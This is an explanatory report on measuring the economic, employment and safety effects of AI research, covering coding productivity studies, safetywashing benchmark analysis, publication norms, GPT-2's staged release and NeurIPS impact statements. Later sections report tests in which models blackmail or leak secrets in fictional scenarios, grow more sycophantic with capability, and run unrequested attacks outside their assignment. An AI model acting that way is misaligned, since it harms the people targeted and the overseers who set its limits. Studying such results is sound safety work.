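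The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. But some of that rise might have happened without AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer's change with that of coworkers in the same months, their main estimate was that AI raised pull requests by a factor of 1.46. Two other methods gave an average effect of adoption of only 14–18%, with weak statistical support, though He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. The extra work looks real, since pull requests became larger, and longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

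Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, because the company's total roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and more of the remaining reviews were approvals without comment. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but this measure would miss many kinds of defect. The company placed no limit on its engineers' use of AI tools, so its gains are better read as an upper bound than as typical of the industry.

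In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the gains from AI tools using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The first generation of tools, which complete a line as the developer types, raised the number of commits (recorded sets of changes) by 40%. Adding the second generation, agents that work alongside the developer, took the increase to 140%, and adding the third, agents that work alone, took it to 180%.

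With all three generations, developers' output compared with no AI was:

| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to weak links: people still have to review the code and decide what to release, and faster writing doesn't make them faster. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights, shows how severe this is. If A is the amount of code and H the amount of human effort at the next stage, both equal to 1 at the start, output is

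Y = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Multiplying A by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and multiplying it by 17.3 raises output by 26%, the most that unlimited code could achieve.

The result of Acemoglu's formula depends heavily on which stage of the work is measured. If developers make 2.8 times as many commits in the same time, the labour cost of a commit falls by 64%, but if they make 1.3 times as many releases, the labour cost of a release falls by only 23%. Putting the 64% figure into the formula gives nearly three times the gain that the 23% figure does. The 23% figure is close to the 27% that Acemoglu assumed, even though the tools are far better than those he had evidence about.

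Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, though by very different amounts in the four, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger or smaller.

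Gains also look smaller when averaged over everyone. The study accompanying the dataset *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covered 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions (short blocks of code) in the United States but raised overall output by only 3.6%. The output figure is for the end of 2024, before capable agents were common. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, all the measured gain came from experienced programmers, although beginners used AI for more of their code.

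### How many firms use AI

Acemoglu's formula also needs a figure for adoption. The longest regular series for American firms comes from the US Census Bureau, which has asked businesses every two weeks since September 2023 whether they have recently used AI. The question originally covered only the production of goods and services, and the share answering yes rose from 3.7% to nearly 10% by August 2025. The Bureau later widened the question to any business function, so a chart that joins the two versions shows a jump that is partly due to the new wording. With the wording unchanged, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026.

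Surveys of workers give much higher figures than surveys of firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites estimates that close to half of American workers have adopted AI. The two kinds of survey need not conflict, because the Census Bureau's headline rate gives a shop with five staff the same weight as a company with 50,000, and many people use a chatbot at work even though their employer hasn't adopted AI.

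Neither figure belongs in Acemoglu's formula, which uses the share of exposed work for which firms will find AI worth using. His value for that share, 23%, is close to the Census Bureau's 22% by coincidence. A firm that uses AI only to write advertisements counts fully in the Census figure, even though most of its exposed work is unaffected.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford have tested whether exposure scores predict changes in employment. They used data from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms present in the records throughout. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by the β measure and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, with employment in June 2026.

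They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it has fallen by 11% since 2022 in the two most exposed fifths and grown by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

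The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. It is concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment has been flat or has risen where people mostly ask AI for help with tasks. The researchers took this distinction from records of how people use the AI model Claude. β does not include it, though it seems to matter more for young workers than total use of AI does.

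Three of the researchers' own checks weaken the case that AI caused the gap. First, exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18% to 9%. That adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. Second, exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. However, by November 2022 they had only returned to their pre-pandemic position, and they later fell well below it. The third and most troubling check compares the payroll data with a large government survey. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the same fifths was 13% in the payroll data but only 2% in the survey, with a margin of error that includes zero.

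Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their results are descriptive and do not establish a cause. *No Widespread Displacement*, their August 2026 summary, adds that the estimates that account for overall changes in each firm's hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

### The explanation from remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that working from home may explain much of the decline in hiring of beginners. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners remotely, which makes them less attractive to hire. The occupations most exposed to AI also tend to be the ones people can most easily do at home, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77.

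Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When considered separately, an occupation's exposure to AI and its exposure to remote work each predicted a fall in the share of new hires going to junior workers. An increase in either exposure from low to high (two standard deviations) predicted a drop of about 5 percentage points in that share by 2025. When they included both at once, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

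The timing gives their argument some support. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring in their data began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. A separate study by the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in jobs suited to remote work earned less than others, but it found no consistent harm from exposure to AI (described in Temple University, 2026).

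Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, and the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell only from 18% to 15%. They also found the pattern in jobs that people can't easily do at home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could in the payroll data, exposure to AI still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and advertisements and defined juniors partly by their role, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll data and defined juniors by age.

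Remote work cannot easily explain why the gap has continued to widen through mid-2026, long after most offices settled into new habits, or why losses are larger where people hand whole tasks to AI. But AI can't explain a decline that began before firms had useful AI tools. AI has probably reduced hiring of young workers in some exposed jobs, but nobody can yet say by how much, and the 19% figure does not measure that effect. The two causes may also work together, since a firm that has already turned a job into written instructions for a remote beginner may find it easier to give that job to an AI system.

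### Estimating the effect of a single discovery

All of this evidence is about AI as a whole or, at best, a generation of tools. A funder usually wants to know the effect of one discovery, which even excellent data may not isolate. In one study, He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of three new models released during the study. As a check, they added an invented release in August 2025, when no new model had appeared, and it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. They concluded that they could not separate the models' effects. Developers' use of AI was already rising every month when each model was released. Separating the contribution of one training method within one of those models would be harder still.

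A funder can still estimate what a discovery would be worth if it changed a particular input. Suppose, hypothetically, that a cheaper way of running models would raise the share of exposed work that AI can profitably do from 23% to 25%. In Acemoglu's formula, the productivity gain would rise from 0.66% to 0.72%, which is worth about $17 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. If another team would have found the same method six months later, the discovery's counterfactual effect is a one-time gain of about half that amount. The estimate depends on the guess of 25%, so the funder knows to examine that number.

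A funder can also use the studies of coding to choose between projects. In the simplified model above, once developers produce 2.8 times as much code, an unlimited further supply of code would raise output by only 1.5%, whereas making the human stage 10% more productive would raise it by 9.5%. A modest advance in checking code may therefore be worth more than a large advance in writing it, at least until checking catches up.

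Effects on jobs are much harder to predict for a single discovery. A funder can identify the occupations the discovery could affect and consider whether people are likely to use AI for a whole task or only for help with part of it. The number of jobs gained or lost also depends on demand for the work and on tasks that don't exist yet, so a precise figure for one discovery would mostly reflect assumptions about these two factors.

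## Estimating effects on safety and deciding what to publish

A cheaper way of running models would raise productivity, but it would also lower costs for fraudsters and let AI laboratories run more experiments on the same budget. An economic estimate leaves out the last two effects. To judge a discovery's effect on safety, an assessor has to work out whether it makes AI systems more capable in general, whether publishing it would help attackers more than defenders, and whether abilities that appear in tests lead to harm in practice.

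### Safety research that makes models more capable

Research meant to improve safety can also make AI systems more capable. This side effect, which Christiano and Habryka argued about, is called a capabilities externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, explain it with three imaginary models. A researcher wants to improve model A's score on some measure of safety. She could build model B, which scores higher but is otherwise no more capable than A, or model C, which scores higher and is also better at everything else. More intelligent systems make fewer blunders, but they are also more useful to people with bad intentions, so it is harder to know whether C is safer overall.

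Work on some safety goals predictably makes models more capable. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy users tends to make it smarter. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, which most AI research already aims to do. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work instead on honesty or calibration (how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right).

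This overlap affects a large share of the field. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39% of the papers, dealt with improving human feedback, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They see no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research. They add that companies have a commercial reason to keep quiet about safety work that makes models more capable, so the published papers may understate the overlap.

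Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure how much a method improves its safety goal and how much it improves general ability. They say a method should improve the ratio of safety to capability, and the most cautious researchers should aim for almost no effect on capability. The ratio alone isn't enough, because a method can improve it and still increase expected harm. Suppose a model's safeguards block 10% of criminal requests, and a new method raises this to 20% but makes the model 50% more useful to criminals. Blocking has doubled while usefulness has grown by only 50%, so the ratio has improved. But the share of requests that get through has fallen only from 90% to 80%, so expected harm has risen by a third (1.5 × 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 1.33).

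Some researchers reply that they must advance capabilities to study the safety problems of more capable systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that researchers can study plenty of neglected problems now, and that the rest of the field will build the more capable systems anyway. Christiano's experience suggests that some safety work does need more capable models, since much of the follow-up to RLHF that he had hoped for had to wait for them. But safety researchers who wait for others to build those models have less time to work before companies deploy them.

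### Testing what a safety benchmark measures

Researchers usually measure safety with benchmarks, but a benchmark labelled "safety" may mostly reward general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for this. The title refers to passing off gains in capability as progress on safety.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would count for more because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from one model to another:

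capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, each w is the weight on that benchmark, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. The weighted sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the scores. It ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mistral model.

Next, they gave the same models a safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. This compares rankings. If there are n models and no ties, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

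ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For example, five models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability might rank 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of the models' ranks differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. The average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
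| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text games | −49.9% |
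| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a laboratory could raise them just by training a bigger model. In other areas more capable models did worse, most clearly by flattering the user more. The correlation in the last row is negative almost by definition, because a model loses points there for every question it gets right.

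How strongly calibration appears to correlate with accuracy can depend on the formula used to measure it. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. It correlated 95.5% with accuracy, while a purer measure of calibration error correlated only 20.1%. A model that is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. But the Brier score also includes a term equal to p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are right. That term is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model gets the better (lower) score although it is no better calibrated.

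Ren and colleagues drew strong conclusions, including that arguing from theory is a counterproductive way to choose safety research. Their numbers support a narrower claim, that nobody can tell by argument alone which benchmarks correlate with capability. They also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a benchmark that gave random scores would have a low correlation too.

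### Later tests

Two years later, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used the 48 that gave usable rankings to test whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge mostly did, but benchmarks of bias or of refusing harmful requests often didn't, and their correlations with one another were frequently close to zero or negative. Scores on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

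One of their cases is BBQ, a test of social bias. One of its questions describes two people who go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may name the man, but so may one that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had already criticized companies, including Google DeepMind, for reporting one part of BBQ as a safety result although it had a 76.8% correlation with capability. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias in recent commercial releases.

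A test's format also affects its results. Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another model, predicted similar rankings on two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did. An improved safety score may therefore partly reflect how the questions were asked.

The evidence is less settled for agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that on several benchmarks, more capable agents were easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own, though its researchers didn't check those findings. For *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), five independent researchers tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and they call all their analyses exploratory. Models that scored higher on two knowledge tests were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60).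 They were also more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and avoiding such behaviour). When the researchers added newer models, for a total of 40, this second correlation weakened to −0.16.

Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. With seven models, they found what looked like a trade-off between recognising that a record of an agent's behaviour was harmless and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The 26 models in *Safetywashing* are a larger sample, but still a small one. If the models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value from about zero to about 70%. Several come from the same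 families, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### What one piece of research caused

Even a precise correlation between a benchmark and capability wouldn't show what a particular piece of research did. The correlation is measured across models that differ in size, data and training, while an externality is an effect that a method causes. For example, a method could make a model more honest without changing its other abilities, and the improvement could show up on a benchmark that tracks capability closely. Another method could raise the score on a benchmark unrelated to capability and also make the model better at everything.

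The more direct check is to test the same model with and without the method. Suppose the method adds 6 points on an honesty benchmark and half a point to the capability score, and that across existing models, each extra point of capability comes with 4 more points of honesty. The capability gain would then account for 2 of the 6 points, and ordinary progress would not have produced the other 4. This assumes that the pattern across models also holds within one model, which a researcher can check by training the model a little longer without the method.

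Ren and colleagues know about this kind of comparison but distrust it as a safeguard. They argue that once a benchmark becomes popular, people stop holding the model constant because changing it is an easier way to raise the score. This is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but it doesn't help a funder determine whether a given project had an externality.

Comparisons on a single model can also miss effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems devised remedies for ten known failures, and the researchers checked whether the remedies damaged the models' mathematics, college-level knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The researchers admit that other abilities may have suffered without their noticing, and they could equally have missed an improvement.

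A benchmark also would not have measured the effect that worried Habryka most, which was that ChatGPT drew competitors into AI. An assessor has to estimate that effect separately, by asking who would use the method and how soon they would have had something as good without it.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Publishing a result can help both people who want to misuse it and people who want to stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine which effect is larger. Its framework covers only deliberate misuse, so an assessor has to weigh accidents, unemployment and the ordinary benefits of open science separately.

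Publishing research helps attackers only if they would not otherwise have worked it out themselves or learned it from one another. They must also come across the research, understand it, and have the money and skill to supply anything they need that it leaves out. Research on defence can help attackers too. For example, someone who has a program that detects fake text can keep rewriting the text until the program no longer flags it.

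The people who gain most are therefore in the middle, skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". The figures here are invented:

| Group | Could use the result after publication | Would have it anyway | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 5% | 0% | 5 points |
| Organised criminals | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| A state laboratory | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

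Different parts of a publication help different groups, so a researcher can release some parts and withhold others. The insight in a paper is most useful to experts who nearly had it themselves. Working code helps people who couldn't have written it. A trained model's weights (the numbers it learned) help anyone who can't afford to train the model.

Defenders also benefit only if they lacked the knowledge and can use it, if publication brings more people to work on the problem, and if an effective defence exists and spreads. Software is a favourable case because programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the repair to millions of machines automatically. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. There is hardly any defence against nuclear weapons,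 and a design for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone protect themselves from an attack.

Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI research is more like locks than software, because misuse of AI often exploits the way people deal with one another. By 2019, for example, criminals had used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. Recognising a colleague by voice is useful, and no software update can stop people doing it. Detecting artificial voices automatically would mean monitoring calls, and would sometimes flag genuine ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

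One of Shevlane and Dafoe's recommendations is open to dispute. They would have researchers set aside the common argument that withholding a result is pointless because another group will publish it soon, and ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible for a conference or a company writing a policy, since ten groups that each expect the others to publish will all publish. But a laboratory that wants to know what its own decision will change can't ignore its rivals. If they are three months behind, withholding the result delays its publication by at most three months, and the laboratory should consider what defenders could do in that time.

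### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue almost any text plausibly. OpenAI released only a small version because its staff feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments, or to impersonate others online. They described the decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure, the computer security practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

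| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Between release stages, OpenAI looked for misuse and shared larger versions with outside researchers. When it released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The outside researchers' findings were less reassuring. In surveys by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's writing an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version that was already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

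OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and warned that this wasn't accurate enough to rely on alone. Suppose the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and the model wrote 1% of the posts on a website (both figures are invented). For every 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of the flagged posts would have come from the model.

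By Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, the case for delay was fairly strong in February and weak by the autumn. At first, few people outside large laboratories could have built such a model. In August, two master's students at Brown University published a copy, partly to show that an attacker could make one. Salesforce released a model of similar size in September, and its chief scientist argued that openness would help defenders. A team at the University of Washington had already built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study how to detect it. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that these teams borrowed their arguments from computer security, where flaws can usually be fixed. The only general defence against fake text was for readers to trust less of what they read, which would also make them doubt true reports.

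The lack of observed misuse doesn't show that delaying GPT-2's release prevented any. Propagandists may have found human writers cheap enough, or OpenAI may have failed to recognise propaganda written with the model. GPT-2 was also not very good. Websites later filled up with machine-written articles and reviews, but people made most of them with much better models. The experiment had few downsides, and it showed that a laboratory could hold back a model while it looked for problems.

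OpenAI then moved away from publishing its leading models. Customers could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's own service, which let the company watch for misuse and cut people off. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI didn't disclose even the model's size, citing competition as well as safety. Such secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to hold a company to account. OpenAI did release the weights of new language models in August 2025, but its researchers first tested how much the release would add to what attackers already had. They trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and computer security, compared it with models that other companies had already released, and concluded that theirs would add little.

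### A biology trial with real laboratory work

The randomised trial run by Active Site is the best evidence on whether people can turn a model's knowledge of biology into laboratory work. It led most forecasters to lower their estimates of epidemic risk slightly. Hong and colleagues reported it in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They registered their plan in advance, then randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of a virology laboratory.

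Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, a rough 95% interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have made success much less likely or nearly tripled the rate.

The results for individual tasks are more informative. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less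 weight than the main result. People with the models also seemed to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

The models of mid-2025 probably helped these beginners a little. A fivefold improvement, which forecasters had said would double their estimate of the risk, is well outside the pooled interval. This is reassuring about those models and beginners, but it is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who are nearer the middle of Shevlane and Dafoe's scale, or about the stronger models available since.

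### Cyber skills from general training

Attacking a computer network requires no manual skill, so a test can come closer to a real attack. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, about a model from Anthropic. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the previous best model. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

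The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. Even so, the gap between test and practice looks narrower than in biology. Anthropic reported that the same model had found serious flaws in real software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

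*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a September 2026 article in The Next Web, reports that OpenAI's newest model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of the UK government institute's test runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse were switched off, so these figures describe the model's tendencies rather than what an ordinary customer would see.

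The source of these skills matters when assessing research. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit flaws, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Outsiders can't check this because only Anthropic knows what was in the training. But it fits what Ren and colleagues found two years earlier, a correlation of −86% between capability and avoiding dangerous knowledge of computer security.

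If Anthropic is right, an assessor who examined only computer security research would have missed the source of the danger. A paper on helping models carry out long programming tasks need not mention attacks. Leaving out a paragraph would not have removed the risk, and banning such research would also have stopped models from getting better at repairing software. The useful decision comes later, when a company has trained and tested a model and chooses who may use it.

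Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The value of this head start depends on how fast repairs spread. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model can find 1,000 serious flaws, that defenders repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, and that attackers will have an equally good model in six months whatever the company does. A three-month head start would leave 512 flaws for attackers to use, and a six-month one would leave 262. Holding the model back for longer than six months would give no further protection against those attackers, because they would already have their own. If the weakness were instead a habit, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and only 1% of the people who still had it changed each month, only 6% would have changed after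 six months.

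## Impact statements, ethics review and funding decisions

By the time a company decides who can use a dangerous model it has trained, the research is already finished. Conferences and funders can ask about effects on society earlier. Some require an impact statement, a passage in a paper or grant proposal in which researchers describe the work's likely effects. Others send the work to ethics reviewers or fund it in stages.

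### The NeurIPS requirement of 2020

The largest trial of impact statements took place at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the biggest AI conferences. In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that researchers submitting a paper should discuss its possible harms as well as its benefits. NeurIPS made this compulsory in 2020, requiring every author to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences".

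The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement didn't apply to them. The organisers asked reviewers to check whether each statement was adequate but promised not to reject a paper because of its statement alone.

NeurIPS also introduced an ethics review. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, report that any reviewer could flag a paper, but ethics advisers saw only flagged papers with strong technical reviews. Of more than 9,400 submissions, 13 reached the advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data.

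### What authors wrote

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, about one paragraph. Some 10% of papers opted out, typically by stating that the requirement didn't apply. Authors working on applications wrote more than theorists did:

| Main subject | Opted out | Average words |
|---|---|---|
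| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Three-quarters of the theory papers included a statement of some kind, although the organisers had exempted them. The shortest statements read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, some of whose authors had worked mainly on analysing the model's possible harms.

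Authors wrote more about benefits than harms in their impact statements. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" and found averages of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. The measure is crude, as they admit, because it misses a sentence about helping hospitals if that sentence contains none of the listed words. But a closer reading of 300 statements, by Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues, also suggests an emphasis on benefits. According to Ashurst and colleagues, that study found that some authors left out negative effects, denied that there were any, or mentioned them only briefly.

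The statements also covered a narrow range of subjects. In Nanayakkara's sample, 24% dealt with bias, 21% with robustness and reliability, 19% with privacy, and 10% with the environment. Only 6% dealt with labour, so they offered little help in estimating effects on jobs. The authors were concentrated in a few places. Two-thirds of the papers had an author at a North American institution, 13% had one at Google, and only three papers in the whole conference had one in Africa.

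In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) asked researchers how they had written their impact statements. They advertised an anonymous survey online and received 50 responses, 37 of them from people who had submitted a paper. Thirty-one of those 37 had written the statement with their co-authors and no outside help. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on it, and just under half had spent less than one. More than 75% believed that reviewers had ignored it.

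Some respondents said the exercise had made them think about the effects of their research. Others resented it, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Respondents probably had stronger opinions than most, for or against. Still, the short working times are consistent with how brief the statements were.

### Objections and replies

Prunkl and colleagues thought the requirement could do some good but listed several ways it could fail. The most basic problem is that technical researchers are not trained to predict effects on society. Asking computer scientists to add a paragraph on ethics may also suggest that ethics is easy, since nobody would ask an ethicist to add one on which definitions of fairness a computer can calculate efficiently. A statement that omits the main risk could give readers a false sense of security. Authors may also treat the statement as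 a formality because they write it when the research is finished.

An earlier experiment supports the objection about expertise. A British funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), asked nanotechnology researchers applying for grants to list any environmental, health or social risks of their projects. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. They later told interviewers that they had felt unqualified for the task. The few who went further had brought in specialists from other fields.

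Defenders of impact statements mainly reply that authors know things outsiders don't, including where a method fails and often what people could build with it. They can use a statement to pass this on to regulators and social scientists without doing a full assessment. If many authors name the same risk, policymakers also learn that the field takes it seriously.

Ashurst and colleagues compared these hopes and fears with the statements. They found evidence that the requirement had led some authors to reflect, and that the statements showed which risks the field recognised. They also found evidence of poor-quality statements and of authors treating the task as trivial. They reported no evidence for or against the remaining hopes, that statements would help people anticipate effects and act on them.

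Defenders of NeurIPS's compulsory impact statement argued that one year was too short to judge it fairly, since authors had little guidance and few examples to copy. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, 92% of respondents said examples would have helped. The argument is reasonable, but nobody could test it because NeurIPS dropped the requirement the following year.

### From statement to checklist

The 2021 organisers described the replacement in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). Authors had asked for more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss these matters. The new checklist covered reproducibility, limitations and research ethics, and included a question on whether the paper discussed potential negative effects on society. Authors could answer no without being penalised. Any discussion of harms now had to fit within the page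 limit, which the organisers raised from eight pages to nine. Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that authors could use the extra page for something else.

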